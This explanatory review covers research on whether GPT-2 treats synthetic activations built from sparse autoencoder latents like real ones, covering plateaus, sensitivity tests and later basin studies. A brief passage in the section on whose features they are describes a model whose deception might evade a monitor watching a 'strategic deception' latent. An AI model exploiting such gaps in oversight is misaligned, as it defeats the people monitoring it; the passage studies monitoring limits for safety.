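# Synthetic activations built from sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2

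## SAE latents and the idea of testing them by perturbation

A language model such as GPT-2 passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Researchers use small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split an activation into parts that a person can understand, such as one for presidents and another for thanks and apologies. To make a synthetic activation, a researcher reverses this process by choosing some of the SAE's parts and adding them up, then feeds the sum to the model.

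*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-2 small responds to synthetic activations as it does to its own, and found mixed results. With carefully chosen latents, pushing a real activation towards a synthetic one disrupted the model's behaviour at nearly the same distance as pushing it towards another real one. But the synthetic activations were clearly less robust to noise than real ones.

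The work was a 2024 project of LASR Labs, a London AI safety research programme. Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova and Chatrik Singh Mangat contributed equally, Jett Janiak was also an author, and Stefan Heimersheim of the safety organisation Apollo Research supervised. The team put the paper on arXiv in September 2024 and summarised it on the forum LessWrong. They also presented a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on attributing model behaviour. Petrova's name comes first in the poster's listing.

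### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Each of the model's twelve layers reads from this vector and adds to it, and the final version determines the prediction of the next token. Below, "activation" means the value of this vector at one layer and one token position.

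A 768-dimensional space can fit only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent many more properties of text than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents each property, or feature, as a direction, and these directions overlap slightly. This works only because features are sparse, meaning that any given token has few of them. The evidence for superposition in real language models is indirect, and Giglemiani and colleagues describe the idea that every feature is a direction as speculative.

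If the hypothesis is right, one would like the list of directions. An SAE is an attempt to learn it from examples. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is a direction, and a direction together with its strength is an SAE latent. A latent is active when its strength is above zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared difference between x and x̂ small, while a penalty on the sum of the strengths keeps most latents at zero. Giglemiani and colleagues write the reconstruction of an activation A as SAE(A) = decode(encode(A)).

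As a simple example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions 120 degrees apart, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, and every bias is zero. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only latent 1 is active, at strength 2, and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which matches the activation exactly. For a mixture of two latents, 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5. It gets the strength of latent 1 wrong and misses latent 2 because their directions overlap and each latent reduces the value computed for the other, an effect called interference. Three directions in a plane is an extreme case. In 768 dimensions, thousands of directions can be nearly at right angles, and the overlaps cause little error when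 few latents are active.

To make a synthetic activation, one skips the encoder, sets the latents' strengths by hand and decodes them. Setting latent 3 to 2 and the others to zero gives (−1, −1.73), which may be a vector that no text would produce.

Giglemiani and colleagues took their SAEs from Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom trained twelve, one for each layer, on 300 million tokens of web text. Each has about 25,000 latents, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. In the SAE for layer 1, about 15 latents are active on an average token, and about a sixth of the latents never fire. The reconstructions capture 98% of the variance in the activations, and substituting them for the originals raised GPT-2's prediction loss only from 3.3 to 3.33.

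### Whose features are they?

Those numbers are good, but they only measure reconstruction. The training objective doesn't measure how the model's later layers use an activation, so an SAE could reconstruct activations very well from parts that the model never uses as separate units. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

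In the forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024), Heimersheim gives two examples of how they might differ. In the first, a language model is trained on data that contains no Wikipedia, and an SAE is trained on that model's activations while it reads Wikipedia. The SAE will probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax because such a latent helps to compress the activations, even though the model's training gave it no reason to develop a direction for that syntax. In the second, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games might find a "strategic deception" latent when the model actually uses a broader feature, such as "power dynamics". Anyone monitoring the latent would then miss deception that arises from the broader feature in a different setting.

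*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (a 2025 post from Apollo Research) adds a case where the sparsity penalty itself causes the mismatch. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. Describing a blue square as "blue" plus "square" takes two active latents, while a dedicated "blue square" latent does it with one. An SAE with four latents will therefore learn the four combinations, and its dictionary will not contain colour and shape, the two variables the model computes with.

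Bricken and colleagues had already encountered a problem like the one in these thought experiments when they trained an SAE on a transformer with randomised weights, which has learned nothing. On an automated test of how well a written explanation predicts when a latent fires, the latents from this network had a higher median score than those from the trained one. Many of them fired on a single token, which makes them trivial to explain. Human raters, however, preferred the latents from the trained model. Bricken and colleagues noted that having so many single-token latents fits the hypothesis that the method learns features of the dataset.

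A theoretical result also supports this. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents whether both features are present for every pair of its sparse input features. A linear probe can read this information from the layer. A direction can therefore carry readable information that no later layer uses, and they advised caution about how many SAE latents a model uses.

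The standard Heimersheim's post proposes is whether someone could tell five real SAE latents from five made-up ones with similar properties, using only the model and not the dataset. This is possible only if the model handles its own feature directions differently from arbitrary ones. Hänni and colleagues give a reason to expect that it does.

### Interference and error correction

The reason lies in how a network computes with overlapping features, rather than just how it stores them. In the mathematical model of Hänni and colleagues, a feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and a later layer reads it by projecting the activation onto a suitable vector. Interference from the other features present makes this reading differ from the true value by less than some ε.

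Small errors can grow exponentially over many layers. For example, a neuron can detect whether two features are both present by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With clean inputs, this gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. But if interference changes the inputs from 1 and 0 to 1.1 and 0.1, the two errors of 0.1 add up and the neuron outputs 0.2 instead of 0.

Hänni and colleagues therefore put a cleaning layer after every computing layer. It preserves the features but reduces their interference from ε to ε/c, where c is large. They proved that a network of width d with these alternating layers can run sparse logical circuits on roughly d^1.5 features at once, to any depth that is polynomial in the number of features. The proof covers fully connected networks with binary features, in the limit of large size. GPT-2 is a transformer, its features may well take continuous values, and whether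 it contains anything like a cleaning layer has to be tested empirically.

If a layer cleans activations by sending both 0 and 0.1 to roughly 0, and both 0.9 and 1 to roughly 1, its response must be flat near 0 and 1 and steep somewhere in between. If later layers of a model do this, a slight push to an activation should fade as it passes through them, while a push large enough to cross the steep region should switch a feature on or off and change the output abruptly. One can look for this pattern without labelled data or an SAE.

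### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel tested how perturbing GPT-2 small's activations changes its output, in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran the model on ten-token snippets of web text. At the last token, they moved the residual stream activation entering layer 1 step by step in a chosen direction, then ran the remaining layers. They measured how far the late-layer activations and next-token probabilities differed from those in the unperturbed run. For the probabilities, they used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ.

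One experiment always perturbed activations in random directions but varied the starting point, or base. Some bases were real activations that GPT-2 had produced from text, and others were random activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. From a real base, GPT-2's predictions barely changed until the activation had rotated by about 40 degrees, whereas from a random base they began to change immediately. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is its activation plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues later called the sudden large change at the plateau's edge a blowup.

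The other experiment used only real bases and varied the target, the activation that the base is pushed towards. Blowups came earlier when the target was another real activation than when it was a random one matched in mean and covariance. The literature calls this a difference in directional sensitivity. The matching is important because directions drawn evenly from the whole space disturb GPT-2 far less than matched ones, so comparing against them would have made almost any direction look unusually disruptive.

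Error correction explains both results. By Heimersheim's rough figures, a real activation has about 100 of a possible 20,000 features active. A random push is spread thinly over all 20,000, so the change in each feature stays below the threshold. A push along the difference between two real activations involves only a couple of hundred features, so at the same length it changes each one more and crosses the threshold sooner.

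In the report, Heimersheim asked readers for trivial explanations of the results and conceded that the plateau result alone shows only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The evidence was largely plots for individual prompts, and the real and random directions separated less cleanly in histograms than in the curves. Confidence in the sensitivity result also fell within months, after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified baseline effects that may account for much of it.

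The hypothesis has since gained some support. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared pushes along a single candidate feature direction with pushes along a blend of two. If only the size of a push mattered, splitting it between two directions would make no difference once each direction's own sensitivity is allowed for, and an exponent p fitted to the points where the plateau breaks would equal 2. If error correction is tuned to features, p should be above 2, because a blended push has to go further before either feature crosses its threshold. For directions built from contrasting prompts ("He ran home" against "She ran home"), they measured a p of about 2.3 across six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with about 2 for random directions. The departure from 2 is modest but consistent, and it is the first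 empirical evidence for the feature-specific part of the theory. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the layers of several larger models move disturbed activations back towards the regions that natural ones occupy.

None of this was available in mid-2024, when Heimersheim and Mendel used their two effects to make predictions about SAEs. They reasoned that if SAE latents are the features the theory describes, adding a couple of latents to a real activation, or removing a couple, should give another activation with a plateau around it. Perturbing an activation along SAE directions should also disturb the model about as readily as perturbing it towards another real activation. They guessed that a perturbation along a single latent's direction would leave the plateau sooner than one spread over several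 latents.

Testing the plateau prediction requires altering only a couple of latents, but the LASR team replaced every active latent in an activation with another, which is a much harsher test. An activation built this way could lack a plateau even if real activations keep theirs after small edits. Replacing every latent does, however, test the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis, which holds that an activation is only a collection of active latents, with no structure in which latents occur together. If that hypothesis were true, almost any assortment of latents with plausible strengths should have worked as well as a real activation.

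## Building the activations and pushing real ones towards them

The LASR team made synthetic activations in three ways. Each method starts from a real activation and replaces its active latents with others from the dictionary, keeping the original strengths. The methods differ only in how the team chose the replacements, so comparing them should show which properties of a set of latents GPT-2 is sensitive to.

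### What a real activation is made of

To learn what a realistic activation looks like, Giglemiani and colleagues examined 2,000 real ones that the SAE reconstructs well. About 21 latents were active in each, and the number varied little. That is more than the average of 15 in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, perhaps because the team left out activations with a high reconstruction error. On average, the strongest latent made up about 49% of the total latent norm (a measure of the combined strengths), and the next one only about 10%. The remaining latents were all weak and differed little in strength.

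The directions of the active latents also overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Two uniformly random directions in a 768-dimensional space nearly always have a cosine similarity within about 0.1 of zero. Latents active in the same activation had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 with one another and 0.18 with the strongest latent, although many pairs were close to 0. If GPT-2 depends on these overlaps, it won't respond to an arbitrary collection of latents as it does to a real activation.

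### The three recipes

Suppose a base activation has three active latents, P, Q and R. P has a strength of 30 and fires on about one token in 500. Q has a strength of 6 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with P. R has a strength of 4 and is at right angles to P.

The **synthetic-random** recipe picks any three latents and gives them the strengths 30, 6 and 4. It differs from a random activation, which involves no latents. Giglemiani and colleagues considered the recipe weak and put its results in an appendix.

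The **synthetic-baseline** recipe also accounts for sparsity by replacing each active latent with one drawn from the ten latents closest to it in sparsity, so P's replacement, like P, fires on about one token in 500. This is the team's main version of the "bag of SAE latents". It preserves the number of latents, their strengths and their approximate sparsity, but not how their directions relate.

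The **synthetic-structured** recipe copies some of those relations:

1. List the 100 latents closest to P in sparsity, leaving out any that never fire.
2. From this list, choose the latent whose cosine similarity with P is closest to 0.42. Call it P′ and give it P's strength, 30.
3. For every other active latent, find one that has the same cosine similarity with P′ as the original has with P. So Q′ has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with P′ and gets strength 6, while R′ is at right angles to P′ and gets strength 4.
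4. Set all other latents to zero and decode.

The 0.42 is the average cosine similarity between two whole real activations after subtracting the decoder's constant vector b. The recipe applies it to a single latent, but that latent accounts for about half of the activation, so it strongly affects how close the synthetic activation is to the base.

Even this recipe copies only part of the structure. It fixes the angle between each latent and the strongest one, but not the angles among the weaker latents. In 768 dimensions, two directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with P′ and still differ greatly from each other. The team reported that the cosine similarities in their synthetic activations did not closely match those in real ones. Only the strongest latent's replacement has to match in sparsity. No recipe requires that the chosen latents ever fire together in real text, so a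 synthetic activation could combine a latent for French with one for Python code.

All three recipes also take the latents' strengths from the same activation that the test then perturbs, which might make the synthetic targets artificially similar to it. The results did not change when the team took the strengths from a different real activation instead.

### The sensitivity test

The test keeps the set-up of Heimersheim and Mendel's sensitive-directions experiment and adds synthetic activations as targets. For each of 1,000 ten-token prompts, the team took the last token's activation entering layer 1 as the base, A, and pushed it towards a target T in steps of 0.5:

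A_pert(n) = A + 0.5 · n · D, where D = (T − A) / |T − A|

Here n runs from 0 to 100 and D is a vector of length 1 pointing from the base to the target. The longest push is therefore 50, slightly less than the typical activation length of about 56. Real and random targets were both about 40 from the base on average, so a push usually reached its target around step 80 and then went past it.

At every step, the team measured the L2 (straight-line) distance that the push had moved the activation after layer 11, the last of GPT-2's twelve layers, which are numbered from 0. They placed the blowup at the step where the curve of this distance is steepest. This method assumes a fairly smooth curve, and they acknowledged that many were not smooth.

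The researchers preferred L2 distance to KL divergence because KL divergence still rose in a step-like curve when they perturbed the final activation, just before GPT-2 converts it into predictions. No layers remain at that point to correct errors, so the step shape may come from the measure itself.

Each type of target gave 1,000 blowup steps. To compare two types, the team used the KS statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A KS of 0.45 means that at some step, the share of pushes that have already blown up differs by 45 percentage points. These were the results:

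| Target | Mean blowup step | Standard deviation | KS against real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.1 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Random | 52.5 | 10.2 | 0.45 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.6 | 13.3 | 0.28 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.5 | 12.8 | 0.11 |

Synthetic-baseline targets caused blowups sooner than random ones, so Giglemiani and colleagues argued that SAE latents hold more information about the model's computation than random directions do. Synthetic-structured targets came much closer to real ones than synthetic-baseline targets did, so the researchers also argued that relationships between latents matter and that a bag of latents is a poor approximation of a real activation.

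The match for synthetic-structured targets is close but not perfect. With two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution, the KS statistic would exceed about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the difference of 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance. The blowups also vary more from one push to the next than with real targets.

### How much of the ranking is distance?

A fixed step of 0.5 covers more of the way to a near target than to a far one. If blowups tend to happen about halfway to the target, near targets will cause them at earlier steps, whatever the targets are made of. The team recognised this problem and repeated the test with steps scaled to the distance:

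A_pert(n) = (1 − n/100) · A + (n/100) · T

Now n is the percentage of the way from base to target. The appendix with these results also gives figures for synthetic-random targets, and for a variant of synthetic-structured that chooses the top latent by sparsity alone, without the 0.42 constraint. The last column below is a rough calculation from the paper's means and does not appear in the paper.

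| Target | Mean blowup, fixed steps | KS, fixed steps | Mean blowup, scaled steps | KS, scaled steps | Implied distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7% | 0 | 40 |
| Random | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9% | 0.62 | 40 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7% | 0.22 | 39 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1% | 0.27 | 44 |
| Synthetic-random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3% | 0.19 | 46 |
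| Structured, top latent chosen by sparsity alone | 50.2 | 0.31 | 54.5% | 0.17 | 46 |

A real target is about 40 away, and the blowup comes 51.65% of the way there, at a length of 20.7. In steps of 0.5 that is step 41, which matches the fixed-step test. Reversing the calculation estimates the distance to the other targets. For synthetic-structured targets, the blowup came at step 43.45, a length of 21.7, which is 55.69% of the way, so those targets are about 39 away. Dividing one mean by another gives only an approximate average distance, but for random targets it gives 40, which agrees with the distance the team reported.

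Distance therefore explains much of the original ranking. With fixed steps, synthetic-structured targets caused blowups 6.4 steps earlier than synthetic-baseline ones. If both kinds of target had been 40 away and had caused blowups at the percentages in the table, the gap would have been about one step.

The 0.42 constraint probably explains why synthetic-structured targets are nearer to the base. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.42 are 1.08 lengths apart, while two at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart. Since the top latent makes up about half of the activation, choosing its replacement this way pulls the whole target towards the base. Consistent with this explanation, dropping the constraint raised the implied distance from 39 to 46. It also worsened the fixed-step match, raising KS from 0.11 to 0.31, but slightly improved the scaled-step match, lowering KS from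 0.22 to 0.17. So the constraint helped only because it put the targets at a realistic distance.

Distance is arguably part of the geometry too, since a realistic activation should lie about as far from the base as a real one does. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that GPT-2 is sensitive to how the latents within an activation relate to each other.

Giglemiani and colleagues noted that scaling the steps narrows the gap between synthetic-structured and synthetic-baseline targets, and they attributed this to distance. They also wrote that both kinds outperform synthetic-random targets in the scaled test, and concluded that sparsity is important there. But in their table, synthetic-random targets are closer to real ones than either of the others in mean, standard deviation and KS. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, since the paper reports a KS of both 0.28 and 0.31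 for synthetic-baseline targets with fixed steps. Still, there is no evidence in the table that matching the sparsity of each latent helps.

The comparison with random activations, however, looks stronger after scaling. With fixed steps, synthetic-baseline targets caused blowups only 2.6 steps earlier than random ones, partly because the synthetic targets were further away. With scaled steps, all four kinds of synthetic target caused blowups between 54% and 57% of the way, close to the 52% for real targets and well before the 65% for random ones. This was true even when the latents were picked without regard to sparsity or direction. The experiment lacks a control that combines directions other than SAE latents at the same strengths, so one can't tell whether the effect depends on the latents themselves or on concentrating an activation in a few directions.

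None of the synthetic targets fully matched real ones, so the results are still evidence against the strict bag hypothesis. A separate control with reconstructed real activations indicates that reconstruction error explains little of the gap, but the structure the team added did not clearly close it.

Other ways of locating the blowup mostly support the same conclusion. One compares the area under the curve with the area of a triangle, so it depends less on a single steep step. By this measure, synthetic-structured targets did much better than synthetic-baseline ones with fixed steps (KS 0.09 against 0.25) but about the same after scaling (0.21 against 0.22). With KL divergence instead of L2 distance, synthetic-structured targets kept a small advantage after scaling (0.26 against 0.32).

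The best evidence for latent geometry comes from measuring how soon the curve stops being straight, which the team defined as the first step where its slope differs from the initial slope by more than 10%. On this measure, synthetic-structured targets still did much better than synthetic-baseline ones after scaling (a KS of 0.17 against 0.37), and synthetic-baseline targets did worse than random targets (0.27). The team suggested that pushes towards synthetic-baseline targets have a steeper slope from the start, so the slope has to change by more before it counts as a departure. The measure may therefore reflect a difference in the early part of the curve that doesn't affect the position of the blowup. The paper gives no figure on this measure for synthetic-random targets, which undermined the argument for structure in the main test.

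### Pushing towards a target also removes the base

A more basic objection applies to the whole sensitivity test, including the comparison between real and random targets. The direction T − A contains −A, so pushing the base activation A towards a target T also takes away from A. A large effect on the output might come from this loss rather than from anything special about the target.

Lee and Heimersheim tested this in GPT-2 small by perturbing activations at layer 6 on about 2 million tokens. They compared "difference" directions, which run from the base activation to another activation, with "mixture" directions, which are the difference between two activations unrelated to the base. Difference directions changed the model's predictions more, for both real and random activations. With difference directions, they reproduced the earlier finding that real activations disturb the model more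 than random ones, but with mixture directions the two had nearly the same effect.

They related this to an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who found that switching an SAE latent off affects a model much more than doubling its strength. These baseline effects made Stefan Heimersheim less confident in the July sensitivity result.

The objection is closely related to the problem of distance. If the target is a distance d away, a push of length s produces

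(1 − s/d) · A + (s/d) · T

so it removes a fraction s/d of the base. At a length of 21.7, where synthetic-structured targets caused their average blowup, 56% of the base is gone if the target is 39 away, but only 47% if it is 46 away. A nearer target wipes out the base sooner.

Scaled steps remove exactly n% of the base by step n for every target. Real and random targets still differ greatly in this test, with blowups at 52% and 65% on average and a KS statistic of 0.62, so unequal removal of the base can't be the cause of the difference.

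This answers only part of the objection. Real and random targets started equally far away, so moving towards either one removed the base at about the same rate even with fixed steps. Lee and Heimersheim found that the gap between real and random nearly disappears when the direction doesn't subtract the base. The scaled test shows that it matters what replaces the base as it fades, but not that directions towards real activations are sensitive in their own right.

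Giglemiani and colleagues' interpretation of the scaled curves fits this narrower reading. Blowups towards real targets mostly occurred between 30% and 70% of the way to the target. They proposed that the model processes the mixture as the base plus noise before 30%, and as the target plus noise after 70%. If so, the test measures where one activation takes over from another. A target with one dominant latent might take over sooner than a random activation with no clear content, which would explain why even synthetic-random targets did well.

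The objection may also be weaker in this experiment than at layer 6. Daniel (2024), Lee's forum write-up of the same work, includes perturbations at layer 2. Difference directions still had more effect than mixtures there, but the gap was minimal when Lee measured L2 distance at layer 11. That is close to the LASR team's set-up, which perturbed layer 1 and used the same measure. The prompts differed in length, though (128 tokens against ten), and Lee averaged the curves instead of locating a blowup in each.

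Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later avoided the problem by removing from each direction the part that lies along the base, then rotating the activation towards what remained. The base still shrinks as the activation rotates, but by the same amount for every direction at a given angle. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model much larger than GPT-2 small, they tested the 33 most active latents of an SAE at layer 2. The exponent p, which is above 2 when the model is more sensitive to single directions than to blends of them, averaged 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47). For directions made from differences between unrelated real activations, it averaged 2.05 (interval 2.00 to 2.10).

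This is better evidence that SAE latents are special directions for a model than the LASR team's sensitivity test could provide, but it concerns latents one or two at a time, not whole activations built from them. The low figure for differences between real activations does not contradict the 2024 results. Each of those directions was an average of 30 differences, which would spread it over many features. Also, p measures how single directions compare with blends, not how soon a push in one direction causes a blowup.

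## Pushing synthetic activations off their starting point

In the sensitivity test, every push began at a real activation, and synthetic activations served only as targets. Giglemiani and colleagues also started pushes from synthetic activations to see whether these have plateaus of their own. The synthetic activations did much worse in this test.

### The plateau test

The test compares four kinds of base activation entering layer 1: real, random, synthetic-baseline and synthetic-structured. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed each base in steps towards a random activation and measured how far the activation after layer 11 moved. They recorded the first step at which this distance passed 20, and repeated the process 1,000 times. A late step means the region around the base is fairly flat.

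Pushes from real activations passed the threshold latest, and pushes from synthetic-baseline activations, which are made with the simpler recipe, passed it soonest. Synthetic-structured activations gave results much like those of random activations drawn from a normal distribution. Both kinds of synthetic activation had given results closer to those of real activations than random ones did when used as targets, but neither did so as a starting point.

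Reconstruction error doesn't explain the failure, since SAE reconstructions of real activations still had plateaus. These reconstructions are also sums of latents, so the problem with the synthetic activations must be which latents the recipes combine. However, the reconstructions' plateaus are limited support for the latents themselves, because a good reconstruction is very close to the original activation, and any point that close would probably be on the same plateau, whether or not it was built from latents.

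The paper states its main result more strongly in some places than in others. Its list of contributions says that synthetic activations do not have plateaus like real ones, and its conclusion says that the synthetic-structured ones lack them. The abstract and the results section say only that the plateaus are less pronounced. *Evaluating synthetic activations composed of SAE latents*, the team's summary on LessWrong, also makes the weaker claim, calling the plateaus of real activations "a lot more pronounced".

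The data support the milder version. The step at which a curve passes 20 is a matter of degree, and the team set no value that would count as having no plateau. They also show the result only as a plot, without averages or KS statistics, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. The stronger wording has some support, because Heimersheim and Mendel had found no plateau around random activations and synthetic-structured activations resemble random ones here, but a threshold on distance can't establish it.

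The threshold also measures something slightly different from a plateau. In GPT-2 small, the team found that the L2 distance rises in a straight line before the blowup, with a slope that varies from one push to the next. A base with a steep initial slope could therefore pass the threshold of 20 early even if a clear blowup comes later, and a base with a gentle slope could pass it late with no blowup. The team had a measure based on the curve's shape, the step at which it stops being straight, but reported it only for pushes that start from real activations.

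The length of the starting activation may matter too. Latents with overlapping directions add up to a longer vector than unrelated latents of the same strengths. Synthetic-baseline activations don't preserve the overlaps, so they are probably shorter than real ones. A push of a given length turns a shorter vector through a larger angle, which could partly explain their poor result. Heimersheim and Mendel had also run their plateau test by rotating activations at constant length, which avoids this problem.

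The team chose the threshold of 20 because it was enough to tell the types apart, and used no other. They tested one layer of one small model with one set of SAEs, and perturbed only the last token of ten-token prompts. The ranking is plausible but needs checking with other thresholds and models.

### Where plateaus come from

Later work has clarified what a plateau is. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), a companion project by largely the same team, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved activations in small steps from one prompt's activation to another's. They used two families of open models, OLMo and Qwen2, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical output stayed close to the first prompt's, then quickly changed to resemble the second's. They call the areas on either side of this change stable regions.

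The jump was sharper in larger models. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate, and the jump appeared and sharpened during training. Stable regions therefore develop through training rather than from the architecture alone.

Prompts with similar meanings also seem to share a region. In the smallest Qwen2 model, moving the activation between two prompts that differed only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust" changed the output almost steadily, as if both lay in one region. There was a sharp boundary between two prompts that called for quite different next words. This comparison used three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar stable regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

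A transformer layer has two parts that could produce such boundaries. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward layer) processes each token's activation separately. Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, suggest that the MLPs produce them. Holding every MLP's output fixed while moving the input activation from one prompt's value to another's makes the plateaus disappear, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed changes the curves only slightly.

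Plateaus in GPT-2 Large also build up gradually. Each layer flattens them a little more and sharpens the boundary, and early layers contribute more than late ones. The LASR team pushed activations at layer 1 and measured the result after layer 11, so GPT-2 small had nearly its full depth to form a plateau.

LayerNorm, the step that rescales activations before each attention or MLP block, doesn't seem to be essential, since a version of GPT-2 Large without it has almost identical curves. That version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and was trained further to work without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm could still play some part in the original. These experiments also focus on prompts that show a clear plateau, but some pairs of prompts show none.

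Preliminary evidence suggests that an MLP in GPT-2 small can act as a noise filter, suppressing small disturbances while passing on large ones. *In search of natural features*, a 2026 forum post, measures how much the layer 6 MLP amplifies a large signal in a given direction compared with a small one. Directions taken from real text scored higher than random ones, and SAE features scored higher still.

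Many newer models have a different kind of correction, but it can't explain GPT-2's plateaus. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern.

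### Basins and barriers in larger models

The most detailed study of how models treat artificial activations dates from October 2026. Finlayson and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They use the word "synthetic" for activations made without any SAE latents, of three kinds:

- **Norm-matched** activations point in random directions and have realistic lengths.
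- **Shuffled** activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation. This preserves the mean and spread of every coordinate but destroys the relations between coordinates.
- **Gaussian** activations are the equivalent of the random activations in the GPT-2 tests.

Instead of pushing in a straight line, Finlayson and colleagues moved each activation x around a circle centred on the origin:

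γ(θ) = |x| · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the unit vector in the direction of x, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The point is x at θ = 0° and −x at θ = 180°. Every point on the circle has the same length, so differences in length can't distort the comparison. The researchers fed the points through one or more layers and examined two properties of the output.

The first measure is norm growth, the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Natural activations usually grow modestly at each layer and lie in a region of low growth, often on a small peak within it. Gaussian and shuffled activations also lie in this region but not on the peak, and at many layers they shrink. Norm-matched activations lie outside the region.

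AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well norm growth separates the groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation has higher norm growth than a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At the best layer in each model, the AUROC for natural against Gaussian activations was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

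These values come from the best of 13 to 15 layers in each model, and the separation varies a lot with depth. In Llama it falls from 0.983 at layer 18 to 0.555 at layer 31. At layer 1, where activations were pushed in the GPT-2 tests, it is 0.851 for Llama, 0.765 for Qwen and 0.618 for OLMo.

The second property is speed, or how far the output moves for a small change in angle. Low speed means that the layers compress differences, as they would on a plateau. Natural activations lie in basins of low speed, but so do Gaussian and shuffled ones, so speed at the activation alone does not distinguish them.

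This complicates the 2024 plateau test, which also measures how quickly the output changes as an activation moves away from its starting point. The results don't strictly conflict. Finlayson and colleagues compared speeds directly across single layers, while the GPT-2 pushes passed through eleven layers, over which small differences could accumulate. A push may also move an activation some way from its starting point before the output distance passes 20. Still, a flat neighbourhood around an activation is weaker evidence that it is realistic than the GPT-2 results suggested.

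Natural and synthetic activations differ more clearly along the path between two activations of the same kind. Finlayson and colleagues drew a circle through two natural activations, ran it through several layers, and found a peak in speed between the two, which they call a barrier. Pairs of synthetic activations generally had no barrier and shared one basin. Barrier height separated natural pairs from Gaussian and shuffled pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.

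A barrier test would suit SAE-based activations well because it could show whether GPT-2 separates two synthetic activations. The blowups in the sensitivity test suggest a boundary between a real activation and a synthetic one, but they don't show whether there is one between two synthetic activations. If two synthetic-structured activations with quite different latents shared a basin, the model would be treating them more like random points than like distinct inputs.

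Finlayson and colleagues also showed that basins matter for what a model writes. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to an activation to change the model's output, for example from English to Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues chose the vector's strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, this raised the share of Chinese tokens to 77.9%, from 74.8% with the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the basins have something to do with the model's computation.

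### Competing explanations

Finlayson and colleagues interpret the basins as error correction. When they inserted synthetic activations into Llama, their norm growth gradually approached that of natural activations over the following layers. They take this as a sign that the model moves unusual activations towards more natural regions. This evidence is indirect, because two activations can have the same norm growth and still differ in almost every other way.

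This idea is also less specific than the feature-by-feature correction that motivated the GPT-2 tests. Layers could pull a whole activation towards a familiar region without treating any feature direction specially.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give two alternative explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, perhaps with broad basins around familiar activations. Or natural activations might lie on a lower-dimensional surface within activation space, like a sheet of paper in a room, and the model would map small departures back onto that surface.

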